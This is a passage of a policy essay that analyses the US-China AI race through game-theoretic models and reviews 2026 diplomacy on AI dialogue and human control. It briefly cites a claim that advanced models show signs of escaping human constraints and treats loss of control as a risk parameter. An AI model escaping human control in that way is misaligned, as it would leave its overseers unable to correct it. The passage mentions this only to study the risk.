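Even with equal terms, each state can gain by cheating. At r = 0.5, a cheater gets 3 instead of 2 in each period that its rival continues to hold back. If the rival starts racing too after one period, both get 1 instead of 2 in every later period. The cheater gains 1 once and then loses 1 per period, so a state gains nothing overall by cheating if it values the next period at least half as much as the present one. At r = 0.8, the threshold is about 85 percent. Reciprocity works only if states can see what their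 rivals are doing and there is a next period, which there would not be if the cheater could use its lead to destroy the other side.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, found that expecting a long future together can also make it harder for states to reach an agreement. States have to settle the terms of an agreement before they can enforce it, and the longer they expect to live with those terms, the more reason each has to hold out for better ones. Fearon suggested that this may explain the early arms competition of the Cold War better than theories that consider only enforcement. An AI agreement meant to last for decades could be stable once signed but take years to negotiate, while the race continued.

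### The RAND model

In a RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) get a similar result without assuming that states compare their gains. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thought in most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, two identical countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace of development and a faster one with less effort to reduce risks.

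In the model, exactly one of two countries develops AGI first. That country receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which covers misuse, loss of control over AI and conflict between great powers.

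Accelerating while the other country does not raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − x, and winning is worth A − B more than losing. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a trust game if c is larger than the left side. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. The left side is then 20, so a cost of 10 gives a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 30 gives a trust game.

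Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive, so even the loser benefits from AGI. People who see the race as a security dilemma would dispute this, because the losing country might be at its rival's mercy. If B were −60 instead of 20, the left side would rise to 40, and a c of 30 would no longer be enough to make holding back worthwhile. The model also assumes that c is the same whether one country or both accelerate, so a country adds no danger by joining a rival that is already accelerating. This is why a mutual race can sustain itself in both games. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the results would change if the second country added to the danger, or if the two governments disagreed about the risks and benefits.

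The formula also suggests a remedy, narrowing the gap between winning and losing. If both countries pledged that the winner would give the loser 25 of its 100, A would be 75 and B would be 45. The left side would fall from 20 to 7.5, so a cost of 10 would now produce a trust game.

In a second version of the model, AGI may arrive in any round, and the countries earn smaller returns until it does. Suppose that A is again 100, B is 20 and c is 10. In each round before AGI arrives, a country earns 3 if both hold back, 2 if both accelerate and 6 if it alone accelerates. A single breach ends the agreement permanently. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, a country can expect 87 from keeping the agreement and 73.6 from breaking it. If the chance is 50 percent, it can expect 63 from keeping the agreement and 64 from breaking it, so the agreement collapses. With these numbers,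 the threat of retaliation deters cheating when AGI is distant but not when it is close, because the country that cheats may win before the other can respond.

### How a leading state might reassure its rivals

A pledge to share the winnings is useful only if the other country believes it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider the similar problem of how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They call this policy restraint, but it concerns how a country uses AI, so the United States could follow it while still developing AI at full speed. Their purpose is to prevent war, since a rival that expected the United States to gain a decisive advantage (a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else) might attack before that happened.

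Reassurance is difficult because the United States would have to make promises on behalf of a much more powerful future version of itself. Its leaders and their aims might also have changed by then.

Patell and Guest's model shows why doing something expensive can fail to prove a government's good faith. Suppose that a preventive war would cost each side 10, and that dominating its rivals would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a peaceful one. A peaceful government would pay up to 10 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 110 because it would also keep its chance of dominance. An aggressive government would therefore match anything a peaceful one would spend, so the spending wouldn't reveal a government's intentions.

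A penalty for breaking the promise works better, but in this example it would have to be at least 100. Damage to America's reputation would probably not be enough, since a country that dominated the world might have little reason to care about its reputation.

Patell and Guest therefore look for penalties that would work even if other states were too weak to punish the United States later. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. More ambitiously, the United States could build AI systems that were unable or unwilling to help with such an attack. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and rivals would need proof that no secret systems existed.

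Other measures could start sooner. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its models should behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, and could tighten the rules on covert action, which currently let the president withhold information from most members of Congress. Patell and Guest doubt that any one of these measures would be enough. They are more hopeful about several together, because rivals are unlikely to be certain that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that it would use that advantage to destroy them. A modest reduction in fear might therefore be enough to prevent an attack.

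Reassurance might also make an agreement to slow down more likely. In the two-state example, it lowers the expected chance of war, and so the weight each state puts on its rival's gains. But Mueller's chapter gives reasons for caution. Reputations change slowly, and foreign governments pay more attention to what a state does than to what it says. Some forms of reassurance also conflict with defence. For example, a country could reassure its rival by leaving its data centres open to attack, but then it could not fully protect them.

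### Whether rivals want only safety

The term "security dilemma" implies that the rivals would be content if they felt safe. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* explains that Jervis described a spiral of competition between states "seeking only security". If one state wants dominance for its own sake, the race is not the result of a misunderstanding, and a rival that slows down to reassure that state may help it win.

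Jervis gave the example of Britain and France between the world wars. They expected defence to keep its advantage, so they adopted a fairly relaxed military posture that posed little danger to Germany. Germany could have felt secure if it had been content with its borders, but it was not, and it looked for ways to overcome strong defences. With AI, it is hard to know whether a rival wants security or dominance. When President Trump says that whoever wins AI wins, a Chinese official could take this as fear of coming second or as a desire to rule.

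In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Rosato (2026) argues from the structure of international politics that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. He also rejects the offence-defence theory that grew out of Jervis's work, which he thinks explains their behaviour less well than his own theory does. If he is right, stronger defences or clearly marked military AI would do less to calm a race than Jervis's argument suggests.

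This view's central claim is no weaker when a rival wants dominance, because falling behind such a rival is even more dangerous. The remedies do change, because a state that values relative gains highly out of ambition will not value them less if war becomes less likely. Its rivals will have to rely on inspection and penalties. Jervis expected peaceful states to reveal themselves by choosing weapons useful mainly for defence. Frontier AI offers few choices of that kind, so even a government that wants only to be safe will struggle to prove it.

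## The view that shared catastrophe outweighs advantage

A state leading the race to build the most powerful AI can still suffer a catastrophe. Its developers may lose control of the system, or a frightened rival may attack before it is finished. People who stress these dangers accept that states care about their relative position, but argue that a well-informed government would hold back if it expected its rivals to do the same.

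### Three dangers for the winner

Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions they find behind most arguments for racing. The first is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments know this and care above all about survival. Neither assumption is certain, and many people doubt that a lead would be decisive. But Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts both should fear the race itself.

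The race could start a war between great powers. A decisive advantage would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so a nuclear power that was falling behind would have a strong reason to stop the leader's project early, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. The leader could avoid this if its rivals did not understand the stakes, but then it would have no reason to race them. It could try to keep the project secret, but enormous data centres are hard to hide. Or its rivals might hold off because they expected to win, but the contest would then be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. If rivals can steal the leader's models, its lead disappears, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

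The winner could also lose control of the AI it built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, but they argue that a decisive advantage makes it more likely and its consequences worse. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's. And a lead becomes decisive only if capabilities improve too fast for rivals to keep up, which also leaves little time to work out how to control the AI.

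Even a fully controlled system would concentrate power. The company, project leader or security agency that ran an American superintelligence would have the same advantage over other Americans as the United States had over its rivals, so a race to protect democracy might end it. This third danger deters racing less than the other two, because the people who decide whether to race may expect to hold the power themselves.

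These dangers are why Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust game. In their illustration, a state gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but their text describes this order.) If the chance that the rival holds back is q, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 1 + q, so a state should hold back if q is above 1/9. That is why they think inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement. The threshold depends on how much better mutual restraint is than the alternatives. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, q would have to be above 1/2.

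The same paper gives an example in which a state races despite the danger. Suppose the United States thinks that a superintelligence it built would have a 10 percent chance of escaping control. It also thinks that if it abstains, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate the world, which the United States considers equally bad. The United States will then build. If an agreement reduced the 20 percent to 5, it would abstain.

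### How great the danger must be

A simple formula in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* shows when the danger is great enough. Let W be the value of winning the race safely, D the harm from losing control, and p the chance that the winner loses control. If neither side builds, each gets zero. A state that races while its rival holds back can expect (1 − p)W − pD, which is below zero when

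p > W/(W + D).

The race is a trust game above that threshold and a prisoner's dilemma below it. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. The post was written partly in reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence would fail unless the probability of doom was "well north of 50%". The formula gives 50 percent only if losing control is just as bad as winning is good.

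The harm from losing the race to a rival does not appear in the formula, even though fear of losing is the usual reason for racing. But the more a state fears domination, the more confident it must be that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. Suppose that W is 1, D is 9 and p is 20 percent, and that the harm from losing to a rival is 1. A state then gets −1 if it races alone, −1.8 if both race and −2.6 if it holds back alone. It should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to do the same. If the harm from losing is 5 instead, the last two figures fall to −3.4 and −5.8, and the state needs to be 71 percent confident. The game is a trust game in both cases.

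### Leaders, laggards and a pause

In these examples, the two states are equal. Roussel and colleagues let one state be ahead, and find that the size of its lead can matter as much as the size of the danger.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, each of two states chooses once whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause until it can build one safely. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when W = 1. If the winner loses control of its superintelligence, both states suffer harm C. The risk of this is zero if the winner paused and 15 percent if it raced, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

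The leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is the gap in capability and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If only one state races, its odds of winning are multiplied by e^(0.15/σ). When σ is 0.1, that is a factor of about 4.5, so a state with an even chance would raise it to 82 percent by racing alone.

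The model gives each state two thresholds. Let P now be the state's own chance of winning at equal pace. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, it prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

C > 5.18(1 − P) − 1,

and prefers to pause even though its rival is racing if

C > 19.7(1 − P) − 1.

The second condition is much harder to meet, because a state that pauses alone is likely to be overtaken. The two states' thresholds produce four "worlds". In Preemption, a mutual race is the only stable outcome. In Trust, a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. In Safe Harmony, both pause. The table gives the values of C for each.

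| Leader's chance at equal pace | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | – | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | – | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | – | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
| 95% | – | – | below 3.9 | above 3.9 |

Preemption is a danger mainly when the states are closely matched. A state with an even chance of winning gains 32 percentage points by racing alone, while one with a 95 percent chance gains less than four, so it has almost nothing to gain by cutting corners. On these numbers, a modest lead is the worst case, worse than exact parity, because the laggard is already tempted to gamble and the leader can still be overtaken.

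A large lead removes the leader's reason to race but not the laggard's. Suppose the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both pause, and C is 2, so that losing control is twice as bad as winning is good. By racing alone, the laggard raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent and its expected payoff from 0.12 to 0.21, despite the added danger. The leader still pauses, because the overall risk of catastrophe is about 6 percent if only the laggard races and 15 percent if both do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offers some evidence that people behave like the laggard. In its laboratory game, fear of falling behind contributed to unsafe choices even among players who were not especially inclined to take risks. But the disaster in that game hit only the player who took the risk, so the result does not show how people would treat a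 danger they shared with a rival.

A smaller prize for winning makes a pause easier to sustain. At parity, reducing the prize, W, from 1 to 0.7 halves the level of harm from catastrophe at which a mutual pause becomes stable, from 1.6 to 0.8. More uncertainty about how to build superintelligence has a similar effect, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the outcome. If W were zero, both states would pause even if they thought a catastrophe would do them no harm.

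That last result exposes a weakness in the model, in which a state that pauses loses only its position in the race. The model includes no lost sales or delayed medicines, and every pause ends with somebody building a safe superintelligence. States that feared a pause might last decades would find restraint less attractive than the model implies. But the model also leaves out the danger of war, which would make racing less attractive.

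Roussel and colleagues think the scope for a moratorium is limited but growing, because it depends on how damaging governments believe a catastrophe would be. They point to opinion polls and to the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. These are signs of concern, but signing a declaration involves little sacrifice, and a moratorium in the model requires governments to fear a catastrophe enough to give up a chance of winning.

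### When developers can change speed

A government can also slow down for a while, see what its rival does and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the model by Fudenberg and Koh whose profit formula appeared at the start, allows for this by letting each of two firms choose a speed at every moment, from 0 for a pause to 1 for racing. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profit, exp(αA₁ − βA₂), grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

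The firms can race, or they can pace by advancing together at speed g and staying level with safety research. Suppose for simplicity that above the safe level a disaster strikes at a constant rate λ. If both firms race, their profits grow at the rate α − β, minus λ for the chance of losing everything. If both pace, profits grow at only g(α − β), but without the risk. Pacing is therefore better for both if λ is above (1 − g)(α − β). A leader that slows to speed g while its rival keeps racing gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress no longer depends on its own. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only if λ is above (1 − g)α.

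These two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. Either could do better by racing than by pacing for ever.
- If λ is between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both stable, and what each firm does depends on what it expects of the other.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a time even if its rival never did.

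With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The region between them is (1 − g)β wide, so it exists only because each firm loses from the other's progress. If β were close to zero, the firms would switch almost directly from wanting to race to wanting to pace, and would hardly need to trust each other.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If g rises to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes racing less dangerous, but it also reduces the growth that firms give up by pacing, and this second effect is larger. A higher rate of disaster also favours pacing. So does patience, if the rate rises as capabilities pull further ahead of safety, because the worst risks then come late in the race.

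Pacing is not possible from every starting point. When one firm is ahead, the arrangement requires it to wait while the other races to catch up. This adds no danger, because the risk depends only on the more advanced firm, but the leader gives up its lead. If capabilities are already far above the safe level, the wait is too long and the leader keeps racing. The leader must also believe that its rival will slow down after catching up. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down for a rival that never will earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing. That difference of less than 2 percent is enough to keep both firms racing.

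Secrecy makes pacing harder still. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that develop models internally and reveal them only after a fixed delay. A firm that breaks the agreement can race for the whole delay before its rival notices, and it keeps its lead when the rival starts racing too. In the middle region, the firms can therefore sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. With the discount rate of 3 and λ of 0.6 used above, the longest workable delay is about 0.09 of the time a racing firm needs to advance one unit. If λ is 0.9, it is about 0.61. When the danger is greater still, the firms pace no matter how long the delay is, because neither wants to race even in secret.

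The players in this model are firms that care only about profit. A firm that falls far behind earns less and less, but never less than the zero it would get after a disaster, so it always prefers coming second to a catastrophe. States may not share this preference. Katzke and Futerman describe states that regard being at an enemy's mercy as no better than extinction, and such a state has less reason to slow down alone than any firm in the model.

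### Whether a shared disaster deters anyone

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In Tan's model, a worse catastrophe does not discourage the race.

Suppose that either of two states could deploy human-level AI first, that the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and that deploying it costs 8. If the system is safe, the first to deploy gets a prize of 20 and the other gets nothing. If it is not safe, both lose 100. The first state's expected payoff is 16 − 20 − 8 = −12, and the second's is −20. Each would rather go first, even though both expect to lose. If both would lose 1,000 instead, the expected payoffs are −192 and −200. The gap is still 8 because the expected harm is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out of the choice between going first and going second. Tan calls the range of prizes for which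 states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that does not launch its missiles first can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to wait. Waiting does not protect a state from a rival's uncontrolled AI.

The algebra is correct, but it compares only leading and following. If neither state deployed, both would get zero, which is better than −12. Tan leaves this outcome out because the model describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will deploy. A state that expects its rival to deploy should race even in a trust game. Tan therefore shows how bad the race can get and that greater danger alone will not stop it, but does not show that a mutual halt would be unstable. Tan expects a leader to put safety first if reliable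 monitoring shows that its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, although the pressure would return near the end of that period.

Getting out of such a race is probably harder with more participants. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, the firms race even though reaching human-level AI has a negative expected value for them.

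### When states disagree about the risk

So far, both sides have had the same estimate of the danger. Real governments may disagree, and the formula from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* shows what could happen if they do. In this example, W is again 1, D is 9, and a state loses 1 if its rival wins. One state thinks the winner has a 20 percent chance of losing control, and the other thinks the chance is 5 percent.

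| Outcome for one state | Estimate of 20% | Estimate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | −1 | 0.5 |
| Both race | −1.8 | −0.45 |
| It holds back alone | −2.6 | −1.4 |
| Resulting game | Trust game | Prisoner's dilemma |

The calmer state races whatever the other does. The worried state expects this and races too, because its payoff is −1.8 if it races and −2.6 if it holds back. Promising restraint would not change the outcome, because the calmer state would exploit the promise.

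Both states would still prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, so a bargain is possible. The worried state would gain 1.8 from an agreement, while the calmer one would gain only 0.5 by cheating. A payment or penalty slightly above 0.5 would therefore keep the calmer state in the agreement. But a state that expects to be paid has a reason to hide its fears, and two privately alarmed governments might each wait for the other to make an offer.

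A state that feared catastrophe enough might stop alone, but this would reduce the risk only slightly. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, if two states are at parity and one rates the harm of catastrophe at 10 while the other rates it at 1, the first pauses and the second races, with an 82 percent chance of winning. The overall risk of catastrophe falls from 15 percent to about 12 percent.

States may also disagree about whose AI is dangerous. Suppose each thinks its own system has a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. If a catastrophe would cause 100 units of harm, each believes that deploying first reduces the expected harm by 20 units. It would accept up to 20 units of other losses to go first, even if the AI had no other value. Tan calls this a "saviour premium" and finds the same reasoning among the heads of leading AI companies. Greater fear of catastrophe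 then makes a state more eager to deploy before a rival it considers careless, rather than more restrained.

It is hard to judge how strongly the people in charge believe in the danger. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, has given a speech that mentioned the risk of losing control. At a conference in January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also said they would favour slowing down if everyone else did, which is how a player in a trust game would answer. But company heads do not set national policy, and Xi's remark does not show how likely he thinks a loss of control is.

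For the risk of shared catastrophe to restrain leaders, they must also expect the harm to affect them while they are in office. Roussel and colleagues note that American presidents face an election every four years, which can favour decisions that hurt the country later. A reader of the post suggested that superintelligence might let the people now in power live far longer, so a ruler could find even a substantial risk worth taking.

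Finally, governments that fear the danger must also know that their rivals fear it. Suppose both states put the risk at 20 percent, but each thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the other puts it at 5 percent and will therefore race. Neither can be more than 40 percent confident that its rival will hold back. Restraint in the example above required 44 percent confidence, so both race, although both would have stopped if each had known the other's estimate. Abraham and colleagues likewise conclude that cooperation depends on common knowledge of the risks.

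Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study a similar doubt. Each of two firms decides when to stop for good, and each suspects that its rival may be a "crazy type" that never will. In one case, each firm would stop at once if the other did. If trust is low, they race until disaster strikes. If it is moderate, they may stop immediately or race to the end, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever. Better information does not always help, because a firm that will quickly see its rival stop may prefer to wait and stop second. A government that wants an agreement still has good reason to share its evidence of danger with rivals, though they may suspect it is only trying to slow them down.

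## The view that a lead should be kept, and how governments have acted

Some people think that a country ahead in AI should refuse to slow down even if its rivals offer to slow down too. They usually have the United States in mind. In their view, its lead protects it and its allies, a treaty would give away part of that protection, and a rival that cheated could take the rest before anyone could respond.

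### The case for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, and thinks a lead of only months might be enough. An authoritarian government that built superintelligence first could dominate everyone else, so he wants the United States and its democratic allies to be well ahead.

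Aschenbrenner takes the danger of losing control seriously, and thinks a country needs a lead to have time for caution. A country that is two years ahead can spend six months making its system safe and still be 18 months ahead, while a country that is two months ahead would fall behind if it did the same. The model by Roussel and colleagues partly supports him, since a leader with a large enough lead has little to gain by cutting corners, although the laggard still gambles.

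How much of its lead a country would lose under a treaty depends on the terms. A freeze on capabilities would preserve the existing gap but prevent the leader from widening it. The leader would lose more under a cap on the computing power used in training. Under a limit like the 10^24 operations in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a country with ten times as many chips as its rival could not use them to train a larger model. The leader's allies would lose something too. Japan, for example, relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence and might come to rely on American AI in the same way.

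Aschenbrenner also doubts that a treaty would last. The nuclear treaties of the late Cold War left each superpower with thousands of warheads. If one side had secretly built 500 more, the other could still have destroyed it, so cheating would have gained it little. If both had agreed to keep no warheads, the first side to build 50 could have dictated terms. Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty that stopped everyone short of superintelligence would be as unstable as an agreement to keep no warheads.

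The more a state could gain by breaking an agreement, the harder it is to rely on inspection to prevent cheating. Suppose that keeping the agreement is worth 20 to a state, a successful breakout (a secret or sudden return to racing) is worth 100, and a failed one is worth -10. The state will cheat unless it thinks its rivals have at least a 73 percent chance of stopping it in time. If a successful breakout is worth 1,000, that threshold rises to 97 percent.

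This argument assumes that a short lead is decisive, which would also make the leader's position fragile. If a few months' lead is enough to dominate the world, one stolen model or badly timed delay could let someone else dominate instead. If a lead brings only a moderate advantage, a state can accept second place, cheating is less tempting, and a treaty is easier to keep.

Aschenbrenner does want a deal with China eventually, once the United States has clearly won. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI, and China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous systems. But China would then be relying on the promises of a country it could no longer resist, which is the difficulty Patell and Guest tried to solve. China would also have a strong reason to sabotage the American project before the United States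 won.

American officials make a simpler version of the case. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium on AI development would lose the country its edge over China. On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China on AI, said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). American models are also useful to attackers, so a Chinese official could use the same argument to justify catching up.

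### How a freeze looks from second place

Many Chinese commentators think the Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse want the same thing. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a reprint from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes three of them. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said American officials want to preserve their country's technological dominance, while companies talk of slowing down so that competitors won't catch up. Ma did not expect any company to follow its own advice: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a trade researcher, thought talk of runaway AI gave companies an excuse for huge investments that had not yet bought them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, also a trade researcher, said Americans assume others would treat them the way they would treat others.

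The newspaper chose experts who agreed with one another, and none of them addressed whether the danger is real. Still, their suspicion is reasonable, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and both sides expect the gap to shrink to two months over the next two years. Each month of lead is worth 1 unit to the leader and costs the laggard 1. A two-year freeze would cost each side 2 units of income and save each side h units of expected harm from a catastrophe. It would also hold the gap at six months, so the leader would keep four months that it was about to lose. Compared with no deal, the leader gains

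h − 2 + 4 = h + 2,

and the laggard gains

h − 2 − 4 = h − 6.

The leader benefits from a freeze even if h is zero. A leading government would propose the same freeze whether it was terrified of the danger or thought it imaginary, so the laggard learns nothing about the danger from the proposal.

An offer on different terms could be more convincing. If the leader offered to wait until the gap had closed to two months, and both sides then stopped, each would gain h − 2, so the leader would make the offer only if it believed h was above 2. Fudenberg and Koh's model includes a pacing arrangement of this kind, in which the firm in front waits while the other catches up. No leading government has offered China a similar arrangement.

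A leader may also expect its lead to grow. If it expects the gap to widen to ten months, it would lose 4 units of standing by freezing at six months, and its gain also falls to h − 6. Both sides then reject the freeze unless h is above 6, because each expects its relative position to improve without one.

Some people in both countries seem to believe this. The Global Times article cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. It also quotes the bank JPMorgan as saying that recent Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had come close to the American frontier. But Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making chips. Both views could be right, since the first is about today's models and the second is about the hardware for future ones.

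Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier added to the suspicion. He called for a slower pace, along with tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation, in which one company trains its model on the output of another's. These measures fit together from an American point of view, because a country can slow down more safely if its rival can't quickly overtake it, but from China's they mean slowing down while also receiving fewer chips.

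### From Amodei's call to the Manchester Compact

Amodei published the proposal in September 2026. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk expressed similar views. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

Chinese and American officials discussed AI for the first time under their countries' trade consultations at a round held in the United States shortly before Xi's state visit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that at this round the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

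By 26 September the US and Chinese governments had announced that they had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and open a channel for warning each other about incidents. Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) that the next round would be in November. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, but the Chinese government's statement, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. Neither government defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

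American officials quickly set limits on dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Three days after the agreement with China, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters (2026) reported how the administration was putting it into practice in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later. None of these steps limits how fast a company may develop new models.

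Some Chinese commentators wanted the dialogue with the United States to go further. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the two governments first agree in November on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share and what happens if it fails to. It also called for more countries to have a say. People involved in the Chinese negotiations said time had been short in September, so both governments had left the specifics for November.

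That month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

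Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan contained no commitment to slow development. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had not said who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

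Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own and that humans should always take part in such decisions. This went beyond the two countries' 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But this description of the pledge comes from Bessent. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control and did not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

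It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, but neither Xinhua's report of the meeting nor AsiaOne's account of his remarks afterwards mentions a round or results. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as set for that month. Abiri thought the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, since a warning channel helps only after something has gone wrong.

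American chip policy was less consistent than the talk of staying ahead suggests. In 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip made to comply with earlier export controls, then reversed the decision within months. In December 2025 it said it would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. China has ordered few H200s while it tries to build its own chips. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, this time to cover foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Trump and Xi were friendly in public, but Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they had not resolved their disputes over chips and export controls.

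On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

### Which game these acts fit

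Both countries kept developing frontier AI throughout 2025 and 2026. This is weak evidence of which game they are in, because states in a deadlock, a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game will all race if they expect their rivals to. A better test would be to offer a mutual limit that inspectors could guarantee. A state in deadlock would refuse, while a state in either of the other two games would accept, and only its behavior once it was sure its rival would comply would show which of those two it was in. Neither government publicly offered such a limit or stopped racing, so the evidence is indirect.

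| Act | In deadlock | In a prisoner's dilemma | In a trust game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company heads call for a slower pace | A gesture they expect rivals to refuse | Sincere, but each would be tempted to cheat | Sincere |
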